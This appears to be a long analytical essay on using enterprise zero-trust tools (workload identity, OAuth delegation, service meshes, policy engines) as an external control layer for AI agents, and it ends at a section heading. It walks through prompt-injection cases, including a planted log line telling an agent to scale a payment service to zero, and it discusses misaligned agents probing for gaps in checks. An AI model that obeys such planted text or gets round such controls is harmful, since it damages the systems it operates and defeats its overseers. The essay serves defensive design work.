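# Can enterprise zero-trust infrastructure serve as a control layer for autonomous agents?

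## Zero trust, and what changes when the caller is an AI agent

Zero trust is a computer security model in which no request is trusted just because it comes from inside the company's network. The system authenticates every request (establishes who or what is making it) and authorizes it (checks that the caller is allowed to do what it is asking to do). Companies that follow the model give each piece of software an identity, check its requests against written policy and log the results. They built this infrastructure for employees and ordinary programs. Some now use it to run AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and making their own calls to databases, payment systems and other tools, with limited human supervision. It is an open question how far the same infrastructure can constrain these agents.

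### The problem with the firewall

For decades, companies put a firewall at the edge of their network and trusted whatever was already inside. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, compare this to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and a single guarded gate, where anyone who gets through the gate can move around freely. The approach worked well enough while staff worked in the company's own buildings. Then employees took laptops and phones elsewhere, companies moved to cloud services, and much of what the firewall had protected was now outside it. Intruders who got past the firewall could also spread easily from one compromised system or account to others in the same organization, which security specialists call lateral movement. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, rank it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies.

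Rose and colleagues wrote that document as guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They trace the idea to a Defense Department strategy called "black core", which moved protection from the network's edge to individual transactions. They also trace it to the Jericho Forum, an industry group that publicized the case against relying on one perimeter in 2004. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

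Google's BeyondCorp, which Ward and Beyer describe, was an early company-wide version of zero trust. Google kept an inventory of the devices it managed and issued each one a certificate. Employees signed in with two factors and received a short-lived token. Google put its internal applications behind a proxy that faced the open internet, and its office network had little more privilege than public Wi-Fi. On each request to the code review tool, for example, the proxy checked that the user belonged to the engineering group, that the device was a managed one in good standing, and that both had a high enough trust level. It refused the request if any check failed. A laptop without a recent security patch could drop to a lower trust level.

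In the NIST guidance, Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions, request by request, on "a network viewed as compromised". They explain the design with an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area then counts as trusted. Zero trust shrinks this area of assumed trust by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects. The checkpoint has two parts. A decision point determines whether policy allows the request and logs the answer. An enforcement point in the path of the traffic then opens or blocks the connection.

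Zero trust rests on two principles much older than its name, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarize them. Least privilege means that a program runs with the smallest set of powers it needs to do its job. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object.

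### One request between two services

BeyondCorp dealt with people at keyboards. Inside a data centre much of the traffic runs from program to program, because developers now split a large application into many small ones, called microservices, that call each other over the network. Google's *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and BeyondProd* dates the company's published account of zero trust for such services to 2019. NIST followed with a supplement to its guidance, NIST's *ZTA Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications in Multi-Location Environments* (2023), whose worked example has a Service 1 that needs something from a Service 2. The request goes like this:

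1. Before any traffic flows, the infrastructure issues Service 1 a short-lived certificate that carries its name. SPIFFE, an open standard, provides one format for such identities.
2. Service 1 sends its request. A small proxy running beside it intercepts the traffic and opens an encrypted connection towards the proxy beside Service 2, and each side proves its identity with its certificate. Repeating that proof for every request would slow the application too much, so NIST accepts one proof per connection and recommends keeping connections short, in some configurations 15 to 30 minutes.
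3. The decision point compares the request with policy. The rule in the example lets Service 1 reach Service 2 on one port, with the GET method (a read) and on the path "/public".
4. Where a user's action set off the request, a signed token naming that user travels with it, and the system also checks that this user may act on this resource.
5. The enforcement point, here the proxy beside Service 2, forwards the request or refuses it, and a record of the decision goes into the log.

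If an attacker takes over Service 1, they can read "/public" on Service 2, as Service 1 already could, but the proxy blocks any attempt to write or to read another path. The blast radius, meaning the harm still possible after all the controls have acted, therefore stays small. This works only if the proxies meet three conditions that NIST borrows from operating-system design: nothing can bypass them (complete mediation), someone can verify them, and they run independently of the application's code.

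The certificate in step 1 can establish more than the caller's name. Google requires a second engineer to review a change before it enters the company's code repository, and a check at deployment confirms that the program was built through the approved process. A caller's certificate therefore gives a Google storage service evidence that the caller is running reviewed code on a verified machine. Because people have read that code, the company can also tell from the caller's identity roughly how it will behave.

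Policy writers rely on the same regularity. NIST acknowledges that organizations often do not know every call their services legitimately make. It suggests recording current requests and writing rules that permit them, a method it calls "observe-and-lock-down". This works to the extent that a service keeps making the same kinds of calls.

### An agent in place of the calling service

An agent in Service 1's place is built around a large language model, which by itself only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes a model without tools as suggesting a list of steps that the user has to carry out. With tools, a program around the model carries out the steps instead. The program gives the model a goal and a list of available functions, and when the model's output names a function and supplies arguments, the program runs it. This request, known as a tool call, might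 query a database, restart a server or send a payment.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes the cycle an agent follows. The agent receives a goal, reasons over its context (all the text available to the model), selects a tool and its arguments, reads the result, and repeats until it decides the goal is met. Each result joins the context, so it can influence the next choice. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, so a result can influence their choices for as long as the notes are kept.

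Most agents need tools from many suppliers, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for finding and calling them. An application hosts one or more MCP clients, which connect to servers that offer tools. In the current version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), every request is self-contained, so a checkpoint can read it without tracking earlier requests. The servers also supply a plain-language description of each tool, which the model uses to determine whether and how to use the tool.

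When the caller is an agent, the code no longer determines which requests will come. A reviewer can find the line in Service 1 that reads "/public", but an agent's program contains mostly the loop that calls the model. Podala Narasimha argues that the agent's behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and every piece of content that enters the context during the task. An agent asked to find out why a website is slow may read logs on Monday and propose a restart on Tuesday. This makes least privilege hard to apply, since nobody has a complete list of what the job requires. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for NIST, asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

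The older guidance also assumed a human user. NIST wrote in 2023 that user actions trigger all application requests, which is why step 4 above checks a user's token. An agent may send many requests after a single instruction, or start work in response to an automatic alert with no user present. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a paper from Google, lists human callers acting at human speed among the BeyondCorp assumptions that no longer suffice.

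A second change is that the data an agent reads can alter what it does. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they are working on, so an attacker can plant instructions where an agent will read them, which is called prompt injection. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, the attacker controls a minor program on a cluster and has it log an instruction to delete or reconfigure another workload. An agent investigating a fault reads the log, follows the instruction as if its operator had written it, and makes the change with its own credentials. Attackers can also plant such text in a support ticket, a web page or a tool description.

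Ordinary software has a similar problem in SQL injection, where text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers prevent it by validating input and keeping it separate from the command, but no equally dependable separation exists for language models. Training and input filters make injection less likely to succeed, but Podala Narasimha concludes that "the model is not a security boundary" because these defenses guarantee nothing and attackers can search for the cases where they fail.

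The attacker gains the use of someone else's authority, a problem older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. The access checks had worked correctly, but the compiler held authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. With capabilities, the user could have passed on only the access the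 user already had.

An agent is a deputy of this kind whenever it holds broad credentials and takes in text from people who hold narrower ones, or none. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task on the attacker's behalf. A common answer is delegation, in which the agent acts with authority passed on by the user it is working for, and the record shows both. Delegation stops a junior employee from using an agent to reach the payroll, but it helps much less when the user is allowed to edit the payroll and the instruction to do so comes from a poisoned document.

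*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the "hijacked authorized agent" in scientific computing clusters, where an agent can do everything the user who launched it can do. A hijacked agent still has a valid login and legitimate file permissions, and it can send stolen data out inside the encrypted traffic to its model provider, which the site has to allow. According to the paper, existing defences check "identity, but not intent".

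That verdict is fair for the clusters they describe, but part of the trouble there comes from how much access the agent inherits. If an agent replaced Service 1 and the rule between the two services stayed the same, the agent could read "/public" on Service 2 and do nothing else to it, even if an attacker had completely taken over the agent. The proxy enforces the rule whatever the reason for the request. But an agent confined that tightly is not much use for open-ended work, and an attacker who hijacks it can use every permission added to make it more useful.

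### What a control layer has to withstand

A control layer is a set of controls outside the model that limit what an agent can do even when the model goes wrong. It has to work in three cases. The agent may make a mistake without any adversary involved, such as misreading a graph and scaling a working service down to zero, or restarting the same server repeatedly because each restart triggers a new alert. Someone may manipulate the agent through its inputs, by prompt injection or by tampering with a tool it uses. Or the agent may be misaligned and pursue goals its operators did not set.

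Podala Narasimha's threat model names the first two but not misalignment, though its central assumption, that the adversary chooses every tool call and every argument, is about as severe as a misaligned agent would require. The cases still call for some different defences. He draws on an observation, popularized by the programmer Simon Willison, that serious harm usually needs untrusted input, access to something sensitive, and a way to send data out or change things, all in one session. Removing the untrusted input protects against manipulation but does little about an agent that is already pursuing the wrong goal. Only limits on what that agent can access, send out or change will help. Such an agent might also look for gaps in the checks on its own, so complete mediation matters more against misalignment than against simple error.

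More exactly, the question is how much harm an agent can still do in each of the three cases with every enforced control in place, and whether it can still do the job it was given. Later sections test particular controls against those cases, using several kinds of evidence. Design documents and specifications show what a control guarantees if its assumptions hold. Podala Narasimha's framework is evidence of this kind, and he reports no measurements. Published flaws prove that a guarantee failed in a particular piece of software, but usually don't show how often anyone exploited the flaw. Breach reports show that a route worked against a real organization, but they cover only intrusions that somebody noticed and disclosed. Controlled tests can measure how often a control stops an attack and how much useful work it blocks, but only for the attacks and tasks the testers chose. Investigators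 can use audit records to reconstruct what an agent did along the logged routes. Deployment reports, surveys and public consultations show what organizations have installed and what worries them, but this information is largely self-reported.

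## What workload identity proves about an agent

When Service 1 called Service 2, the proxy could apply the right rule only because a certificate established that the caller was Service 1. An agent needs a certificate too, and how much a company can conclude from it depends on what the system checked before issuing it.

### How a running program gets a name

The old way to identify a program is to store a password or an API key with it. Static API keys are an antipattern for agents, according to *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Anyone who copies a key can use it, usually for a long time, and the key does not show who is using it.

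The SPIFFE standard does away with the stored secret, and SPIRE is software that implements the standard. SPIRE has a central server, which signs identities, and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.) The process, which SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes in detail, goes roughly like this:

1. An administrator registers the program. The entry, according to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, contains a name, a set of properties that a process must have to receive that name, and a parent, which ties the entry to particular machines. A property might be a Unix user ID or a Kubernetes service account.
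2. The helper proves which machine it is running on. On Amazon's cloud it sends the server an identity document that Amazon issues to the machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon. In a company's own data centre, a key held in a security chip can do the same job. This is attestation of the machine.
3. The server sends the helper the entries for programs entitled to run on that machine. The helper obtains a signed certificate for each and keeps it ready.
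4. The program opens a local connection to the helper and requests its identity. The helper gets the process's number from the operating system and uses it to look up the process's properties. This is attestation of the process.
5. The helper compares what it found with the registered properties and hands over the matching certificate.
6. The program connects to another service by mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys.

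The helper replaces each certificate before it expires (rotation). SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of one hour for a certificate and five minutes for a signed token. Programs send tokens with individual requests, so a token can still identify the caller when a gateway ends the encrypted connection and doesn't pass on the caller's certificate.

### What the certificate leaves out

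A service that accepts the certificate has good evidence that the caller is a process with the registered properties, running on a machine that the SPIRE server recognizes. The properties the administrator chose determine how precisely the certificate identifies the software. If the entry lists only a Kubernetes service account, any program deployed under that account gets the identity. A guide from Evertrust, a vendor of certificate software, lists stricter options, including the digest of the container image, a fingerprint that changes whenever the packaged code changes.

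Even a fingerprint covers only the program that runs an agent's loop, which is the less important part. The model often runs on a provider's servers, and the prompt, the task and the user's request usually arrive after the process has started, so attestation covers none of them. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, similarly argues that a workload's identity confirms what it is, but that an agent's behaviour matters as well. South suggests adding the model, its provider and its version to the agent's identity token. A company could then keep an unapproved model away from payroll, but a reviewer could infer little about a model's next request from its version number.

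A prompt injection doesn't show up either. The hijacked process still has the same image and service account and runs on the same machine, so if the helper attested it again, it would get the same result. The process still receives new certificates on schedule, and mutual TLS correctly authenticates the attacker's request as coming from the agent.

Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials, so planted text cannot make the model print them. The program around the model attaches the credentials to requests instead. An attacker then has to work through the agent, while it is running and on the routes open to it, and cannot use the agent's identity elsewhere. Within those limits, the attacker can still do everything the agent can do.

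The evidence is also weaker outside the company that runs the infrastructure. A supplier can't see the machines a customer's agent runs on, so South considers SPIFFE a poor fit between organizations that don't share control of the infrastructure. Many agents have much less evidence of their identity. South describes how MCP adopted a method that let any client register itself with a server and receive an identifier with no link to an accountable person or company.

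### Many sessions under one name

SPIRE gives names to processes, and a single process may run many agent sessions for different people. Suppose one session prepares a budget from finance files while another answers questions about parental leave from HR files, and both run as "office-assistant". A policy based on that name alone has to allow access to both sets of files. Text planted in the budget spreadsheet can then cause the first session to read the HR files, and the log will show an ordinary request from office-assistant. If the company blocks the name to stop this, it also cuts off everyone asking about leave.

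The same thing happens when agents launch other agents. At a July 2026 meeting of WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that run on the credentials of the agent that started them. Every request looks to the receiving service as if it came from the parent. The minutes record some doubt about whether this needed a new standard. One participant asked how agents could share a credential if using it requires proof of a private key, and another thought existing OAuth mechanisms could prevent the sharing. Requiring a private key makes it hard to use a copied credential on another machine, but it doesn't distinguish between sub-agents that run inside one process and use the same key.

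Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration system that uses certificates to identify services and puts the user and the agent in a signed token that travels with the request. Red Hat rejected giving every user's session its own certificate because the approach would scale poorly. SPIRE registers long-lived programs when someone deploys them, whereas users log in and out all day.

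### Adding the user

These tokens usually come from OAuth 2.0, a standard by which an authorization server grants a program limited access, often after a user approves. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an IETF standard (RFC 8693), defines how a program can trade one token for another and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the service receiving it cannot tell the program from the user. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the token identifies both.

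For delegation, the agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the user, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The server validates both and issues a new token with the user as its subject and the agent in a field called "act", for actor. But the server can omit the agent from the new token, so a company can adopt token exchange and still end up with impersonation.

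In Red Hat's demonstration, the token exchange happens outside the agent. A user, Alice, logs in and asks an agent called summarizer-tech to summarize a document. A proxy intercepts her request, trades her login token for one that identifies both her and the agent, and passes it on. The document service checks the token's signature and queries a policy engine before releasing the document. The agent's code contains no security logic, so its developers can't implement it incorrectly.

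Token formats differ in where they identify the user and the agent. Red Hat's token has the agent as its subject and Alice as the actor, the reverse of the usual order in RFC 8693. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in the subject field and the agent in the "client_id" field. A service written for one arrangement could misread a token that uses another and apply the agent's permissions when it should apply the user's. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points to the lack of a consistent profile for these relationships and proposes one.

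If summarizer-tech passes work to a second agent, the new token can include a nested record of the earlier actors, so an investigator can read the path back to Alice. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that under RFC 8693 the earlier actors are for information only. The standard does not define how to preserve or validate the path, so a service that relies on that record must trust every party that helped write it.

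### The intersection rule

Once a request identifies both the user and the agent, policy can take account of both. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) proposes that an agent working for a user should have only the permissions that both of them hold:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

Suppose a user may read finance and HR files, and the agent may read finance and engineering files.

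| Files | User alone | Agent's own limit | User working through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HR | Yes | No | No |
| Engineering | No | Yes | No |

Together they can read finance files only. Red Hat applies the rule to every actor in a chain, so adding another agent can remove permissions but never add any. Its demonstration has five documents, three users and four agents. One user, Bob, can open three documents himself but only two of them through the agent summarizer-tech.

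The rule stops two kinds of misuse in the example. The user can't get engineering files by asking the agent to fetch them, which would be the confused deputy problem from Hardy's compiler. And if a poisoned document instructs the agent to collect HR records, the document service denies the request, even though the user could have opened those records directly. Neither protection depends on the model detecting the misuse.

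The agent can still read all the finance files. If the user asked for a summary of one invoice, planted text can direct the agent to read the salary budget and acquisition plans, because both parties may read them and the rule doesn't limit access to the files the task needs. The rule also doesn't govern what happens to a file after the agent has read it. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could read something for Alice and repeat it to Carol, who has no right to see it. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output, but finds that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions.

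The rule removes more access when the agent's own permissions are narrower. Red Hat's reviewer-general agent may read every department's files, so when it acts for a user, it can read everything that user can. The situation was similar on the scientific clusters that Li and colleagues studied.

Red Hat's policy engine also rejects any request without a user behind it. This is safe, but it rules out agents that start without a user, such as one that responds to a server failure overnight. Kasselman and colleagues allow an agent to obtain a token on its own behalf. In that case, there are no user permissions to intersect with the agent's, so only the agent's own permissions limit what it can do.

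To narrow access further, Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens inside a tool that consists of several services. The tool exchanges the agent's token for one that covers a single transaction with fixed details, such as the amount of a payment. Someone who finds that token in a log file can't use it to make a larger payment. However, the token doesn't prevent an incorrect payment if the agent requested the wrong amount to begin with.

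For sensitive actions, the authorization server can ask the user for approval, for example through a phone notification. Kasselman and colleagues insist on this check because clicking "approve" in the agent's own window does not count as authorization. South warns that people will start approving requests by reflex. In one of the paper's examples, a single instruction to reallocate an advertising budget triggers hundreds of calls within seconds.

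The best solution would be to derive permissions from the task. Kasselman and colleagues expect someone to translate a task into a list of required permissions before the agent requests access, but they leave the method out of their draft.

### Services that do not read the token

The demonstration works partly because Red Hat wrote the document service. Most companies also want agents to use outside services, which have their own credentials and permission systems. *The last mile* (Red Hat, 2026) adds a gateway that reads the delegation token, computes the intersection and obtains a short-lived credential for the outside service. For files on Amazon's storage service, the gateway requests temporary credentials with a restriction attached, and Amazon allows only what both the gateway's role and that restriction permit. Slack doesn't offer credentials that narrow, so in this design the gateway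 filters individual calls to Slack.

Red Hat presents Amazon's check as a backstop against errors in Red Hat's own code. It works for errors that occur after the gateway has written the restriction. If the gateway computes the wrong intersection, Amazon will enforce the wrong restriction, which could allow anything up to the limit of the role. The gateway is also the only component that holds the master credentials, which keeps them away from the agents but makes the gateway a very attractive target.

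### Stopping an agent and cancelling its credentials

Shutting down a misbehaving agent stops the process, but any token that a thief has copied or the agent has passed to another agent stays valid until it expires or somebody cancels it. Cancelling a token while leaving the agent running is not enough either, because the agent is still registered and can request another.

To cut an agent off completely, an operator has to stop the process, remove its registration so that it cannot renew its credentials, and get every service to reject the ones already issued. South distinguishes between revoking an agent's access and de-provisioning the agent, which means removing its identity and everything attached to it. If the operator only revokes access, the identity may keep its registrations and trust relationships, and an attacker could later revive it. SPIRE lets an administrator set an expiry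 date on a registration entry, but its documentation warns that this is for managing data and is "not a security feature".

Token exchange makes access harder to revoke. Jones specifies that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the old one does not generally cancel the new one. If the authorization server doesn't require the requesting program to identify itself, anyone holding a stolen token can exchange it for others. South calls revocation "largely unsolved", particularly for tokens that agents can narrow in scope and pass on without contacting a central server.

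Short token lifetimes are the usual substitute for explicit revocation, and Kasselman and colleagues treat them as an alternative to it. An agent that makes r calls a minute with a token that has t minutes left can make r × t more calls. The table shows the maximum at 60 calls a minute, assuming that the token is stolen, or an attempt to stop the agent fails, just after the token is issued.

| Lifetime | Where it applies | Calls still possible |
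|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | SPIRE's default for tokens | 300 |
| 15 minutes | Amazon credentials in Red Hat's demonstration | 900 |
| 1 hour | SPIRE's default for certificates | 3,600 |
| 12 hours | Longest setting Red Hat gives for the Amazon credentials | 43,200 |

If the theft is equally likely at any point in the token's life, the average is half of these figures, or 150 calls for a five-minute token and 1,800 for a one-hour token. Either is enough to copy a set of files or delete a database, which may take only one call. The figures also assume that renewal has stopped. If the agent can still renew its token, the token's lifetime does not limit the number of calls. A certificate is harder to steal than a plain token because the thief also needs its private key.

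South proposes limiting how many times a token can be used as well as how long it lasts. A 20-call limit holds however fast the agent works and however late the operator notices a problem. The services that accept the token would have to keep a shared count of its uses, or a thief could make 20 calls to each of them.

The other approach is to notify services faster. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets an identity provider tell other services that a session has ended or that an account looks compromised. Under the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, a service that receives such a notice must stop accepting the affected tokens without undue delay. But the draft makes subscribing optional, and a service that hasn't subscribed will keep accepting those tokens until they expire.

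### The standards in late 2026

South's October 2025 paper concluded that existing standards work well for an agent that uses tools inside one organization while its user is present, but are inadequate when agents cross organizational boundaries, work for hours without the user, or delegate tasks to other agents. It also warned that vendors were building separate agent identity systems that might not work together.

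The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is the main attempt so far to combine existing standards, and it deliberately proposes no new protocol. Its six authors work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. The draft treats an agent as a workload, gives it exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE name, and uses OAuth for delegation.

At the July meeting, several WIMSE participants supported the draft, but one objected that it conflated definitions, and another doubted that all agents are workloads, since some have only a client identifier and a secret. In IETF minutes from June 2026, Charles Eckel, the director responsible for the group, thought the work fitted the spirit of the group's charter but was not clearly among its listed tasks. The group adopted the draft anyway, and by September a working group version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced Kasselman and colleagues'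 original. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change a great deal before it becomes a standard.

The underlying standards are also unfinished. In July the group's documents on workload identifiers, credentials and mutual TLS were still IETF drafts, although the one on credentials had reached its last call for comments. Prasad and colleagues revised their proposal for verifiable delegation chains in June and redirected it to the IETF's OAuth group. It now offers six profiles, which vary in how much of the chain a token discloses and how a service can verify it.

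Some newer proposals go beyond identity. In early September, contributors to the IETF's WIMSE mailing list discussed how to tie an OAuth authorization to the specific arguments of a tool call. Such a token could limit a hijacked agent to reading one invoice and no other finance files, as long as something other than the agent chose the invoice.

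## How service meshes and policy engines decide on a request

After a company identifies a caller, it still has to decide whether to carry out the request. Usually several checkpoints decide in turn, each with different information about the call. An example from Podala Narasimha's framework, published in October 2026, shows how a harmful call can pass some checkpoints and fail others.

### A planted log line

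The example uses Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. An operator declares how many copies of a program there should be, and Kubernetes starts or stops copies to match. Changing that number, called scaling, is routine, so a company that uses an agent to deal with faults will probably let it scale services, but scaling a service to zero takes it offline.

The attack is a prompt injection through a log. The attacker's program runs in "prod-payments", the Kubernetes namespace (a section of the cluster) where a company runs its payment services. The program writes a log line with an instruction for any agent that reads it: free up capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. An operations agent follows the instruction and calls the k8s_scale tool with the namespace prod-payments, the service checkout and a count of zero.

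In Podala Narasimha's design, the call has to travel some distance before anything happens:

1. The agent sends the call to an agent gateway, a proxy between agents and their tools that understands tool calls.
2. The gateway forwards it to a tool server, which holds the credentials for the cluster.
3. The tool server sends a request to the Kubernetes API server, which receives all changes to the cluster.
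4. The API server runs its own checks and makes the change.

A service mesh can carry the traffic in the first two steps. The paper suggests a mesh as one way to encrypt that traffic but gives no mesh rule, so the rule below is an addition to the example.

### What a mesh rule can match

A service mesh is a layer of proxies, like the pair beside Service 1 and Service 2, that encrypts, authenticates and authorizes traffic between services. Istio is a widely used mesh. As Istio's *Authorization Policy* explains, a rule can specify:

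- the source of the request, such as the identity in the caller's certificate, its namespace or its IP address
- the operation, which means the host, port, HTTP method and path
- further conditions, such as who issued the signed token that came with the request.

A request has to satisfy every part of the rule. One sample rule lets a program called "sleep" read any path beginning with "/info", as long as its token comes from Google. If a service has no allow rules, Istio accepts every request that no rule denies, so installing the mesh does not restrict anyone until somebody writes a policy.

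Some proxies can check only part of this. A proxy that works at the connection level (layer 4) does not read the requests sent over a connection. According to Istio's *Use Layer 4 security policy*, such a proxy can match only the caller's identity and namespace, IP addresses and the port. If an administrator gives it a rule that mentions an HTTP method, it denies the connection. Rules about methods, paths and tokens need a proxy that reads each request (layer 7).

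Istio's *Enforce authorization policies* demonstrates the difference between connection-level and request-level rules with a small online bookshop. A connection-level rule first lets only one program reach the product page. A request-level rule then lets a second program read the page, but the proxy rejects that program's DELETE request. With connection-level rules alone, any program that could connect could also have sent the DELETE request.

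For the operations agent, a request-level rule might let the identity "ops-agent" send POST requests to the gateway's path for tool calls. The hijacked agent has that identity and uses the right method and path, so the mesh allows the call. The number of copies, zero, is in the request body, and Istio's rules have no field for the body, so a call to set ten copies would match the same rule. The closest option in Istio's *Authorization Policy Conditions* is an experimental key that can match details such as the table a MySQL query updates.

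This gap is not unique to Istio. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical zero-trust policy as a list of facts about the user, the device and the resource, such as whether the user logged in with two factors and whether the device is patched. It points out that such a policy has no field for the action.

In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) call the cluster's service mesh "too coarse" for agents that need access to internal systems. They don't elaborate, but the design of Agyn, their open-source platform for running agents, suggests that the problem is identity. Istio usually identifies a caller by its Kubernetes service account, which many agent sessions may share. Agyn starts a separate instance of an agent for each user and task, issues it a certificate at launch, and deletes the identity when the instance stops, by default after five idle minutes. Access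 rules then limit each agent to the services it needs. Agyn also keeps tool credentials out of the container that runs the model's loop by putting them in separate containers.

This is close to the per-session certificates that Red Hat rejected as hard to scale, and Benkovich and Valkov publish no measurements of how their design scales. It would stop one session from using another's access, but it would not block the call to scale checkout to zero, because the access rules they describe control which services an agent can reach, not the arguments it sends.

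A company can extend the mesh instead of replacing it. Istio can pass a request to an external authorization system before applying its own rules. It can also use agentgateway, a proxy built for agent and MCP traffic, instead of its standard proxy. Istio's *Use agentgateway* notes that this option is off by default.

### Checking the arguments

In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway is the first checkpoint that reads the tool call's arguments. It authenticates the agent and the user, then queries a policy engine to determine whether to allow the call. A policy engine runs separately from the programs that rely on its decisions. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a popular open-source engine, takes structured data as input, evaluates it against written policies and returns a decision, which the program that sent the query must enforce. In this design, the input includes the agent, the user, the tool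 and its arguments, and a description of the session.

OPA's policies are in a language called Rego. This is the rule against scaling to zero, with its message reworded:

```
deny contains "an agent may not take a service offline" if {
    input.tool == "k8s_scale"
    input.args.replicas == 0
}
```

The rule applies only if both conditions inside the braces are true. It then adds the message to a list of objections, and every rule that could allow the call requires that list to be empty. If no rule allows a call, the policy denies it by default. The agent's call meets both conditions, so the gateway denies it.

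OPA can return more than a single yes or no. This policy returns whether to allow the call and whether a person has to approve it first. A request for three copies of checkout would need approval, because scaling can disrupt a production service. The gateway would hold the call and show an engineer the exact arguments and a preview of the change. An approval covers only that tool with those arguments, and it expires, so the agent cannot reuse it for something else.

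Amazon Web Services uses another policy language, Cedar, in its products. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes rules that either permit or forbid an action on a resource by a principal, meaning whoever is making the request. Conditions can refer to the context, such as the time or the arguments of a call. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a single matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit". The limit on the agent would be one "forbid" rule for the scale action that applies when the count is zero, and adding a "permit" elsewhere could not accidentally undo it.

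In both languages, a missing field or an error can keep a prohibition from applying. In Rego, a reference to a missing field is "undefined", and a rule that depends on it does not apply. If a new version of the tool called its argument "count" instead of "replicas", the rule above would stop matching, and nothing would report an error. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar's engine ignores any policy that causes an error, including a "forbid". Cedar has a validator that catches most of these errors beforehand by comparing policies with a schema, which lists the application's data types and actions. Podala Narasimha's gateway also offers some protection, because it stores a fingerprint of each tool's description and schema at approval and quarantines the tool's server if they change.

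### What automated analysis can prove

Administrators can test a policy only against the requests they think to try. Cedar's designers kept the policy language simple enough for a program to analyze policies across all possible requests. Its analysis tool translates policies into logical formulas, and a solver then searches for a request that only one of two policy sets allows. The solver returns the request as a counterexample if it finds one. Proving that none exists shows that the two sets allow exactly the same requests.

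Cutler and colleagues demonstrate this on a to-do list application. In the original policies, one rule lets every user create lists and view their own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. When someone simplifies the policies by merging the two rules, the solver finds that an intern named Aaron can no longer view the lists he owns. In their experiments the analysis took 75.1 milliseconds on average, fast enough to run on every policy change. They write that no earlier authorization language, which would include Rego, had an encoding with the same combination of guarantees.

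The same method can prove that a policy never exceeds a limit. Suppose P is a company's full set of policies for the operations agent, and L is a simple policy that allows everything except scaling to zero. The solver has to show that

requests allowed by P ⊆ requests allowed by L

P allows nothing outside L. The proof covers every agent, namespace and combination of rules the schema can express. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) call a limit like L a ceiling. They also use floors, which are sets of requests the final policy must allow.

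Podala Narasimha's Rego policy, which he presents as illustrative, shows why floors are useful. The only rule that allows an agent to scale anything applies to namespaces beginning with "prod-". Because the policy refuses requests by default, an agent cannot scale a service in a development namespace, although his table of permissions says it may do so without approval. The error is safe, and each rule looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer could easily miss it.

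A proof only compares the policy with a formal statement of what the company wants, and that statement can be wrong. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, the requirement is that band members may download the tracks on an album. If the schema records "band member" as a job title, members of any band can download the album, and no later check can detect the mistake. They also tested a language model for errors of meaning. When it wrote Cedar policies directly from requirements, 132 of 200 were equivalent to the reference version, compared with 178 when it worked towards separately reviewed floors and ceilings. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for tool calls, and reports that its checks for structural defects repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer.

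Cedar's analysis also considers one request at a time, but harm can build up over several permitted calls. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine that can prove limits on call sequences of any length.

### The same limit at the API server

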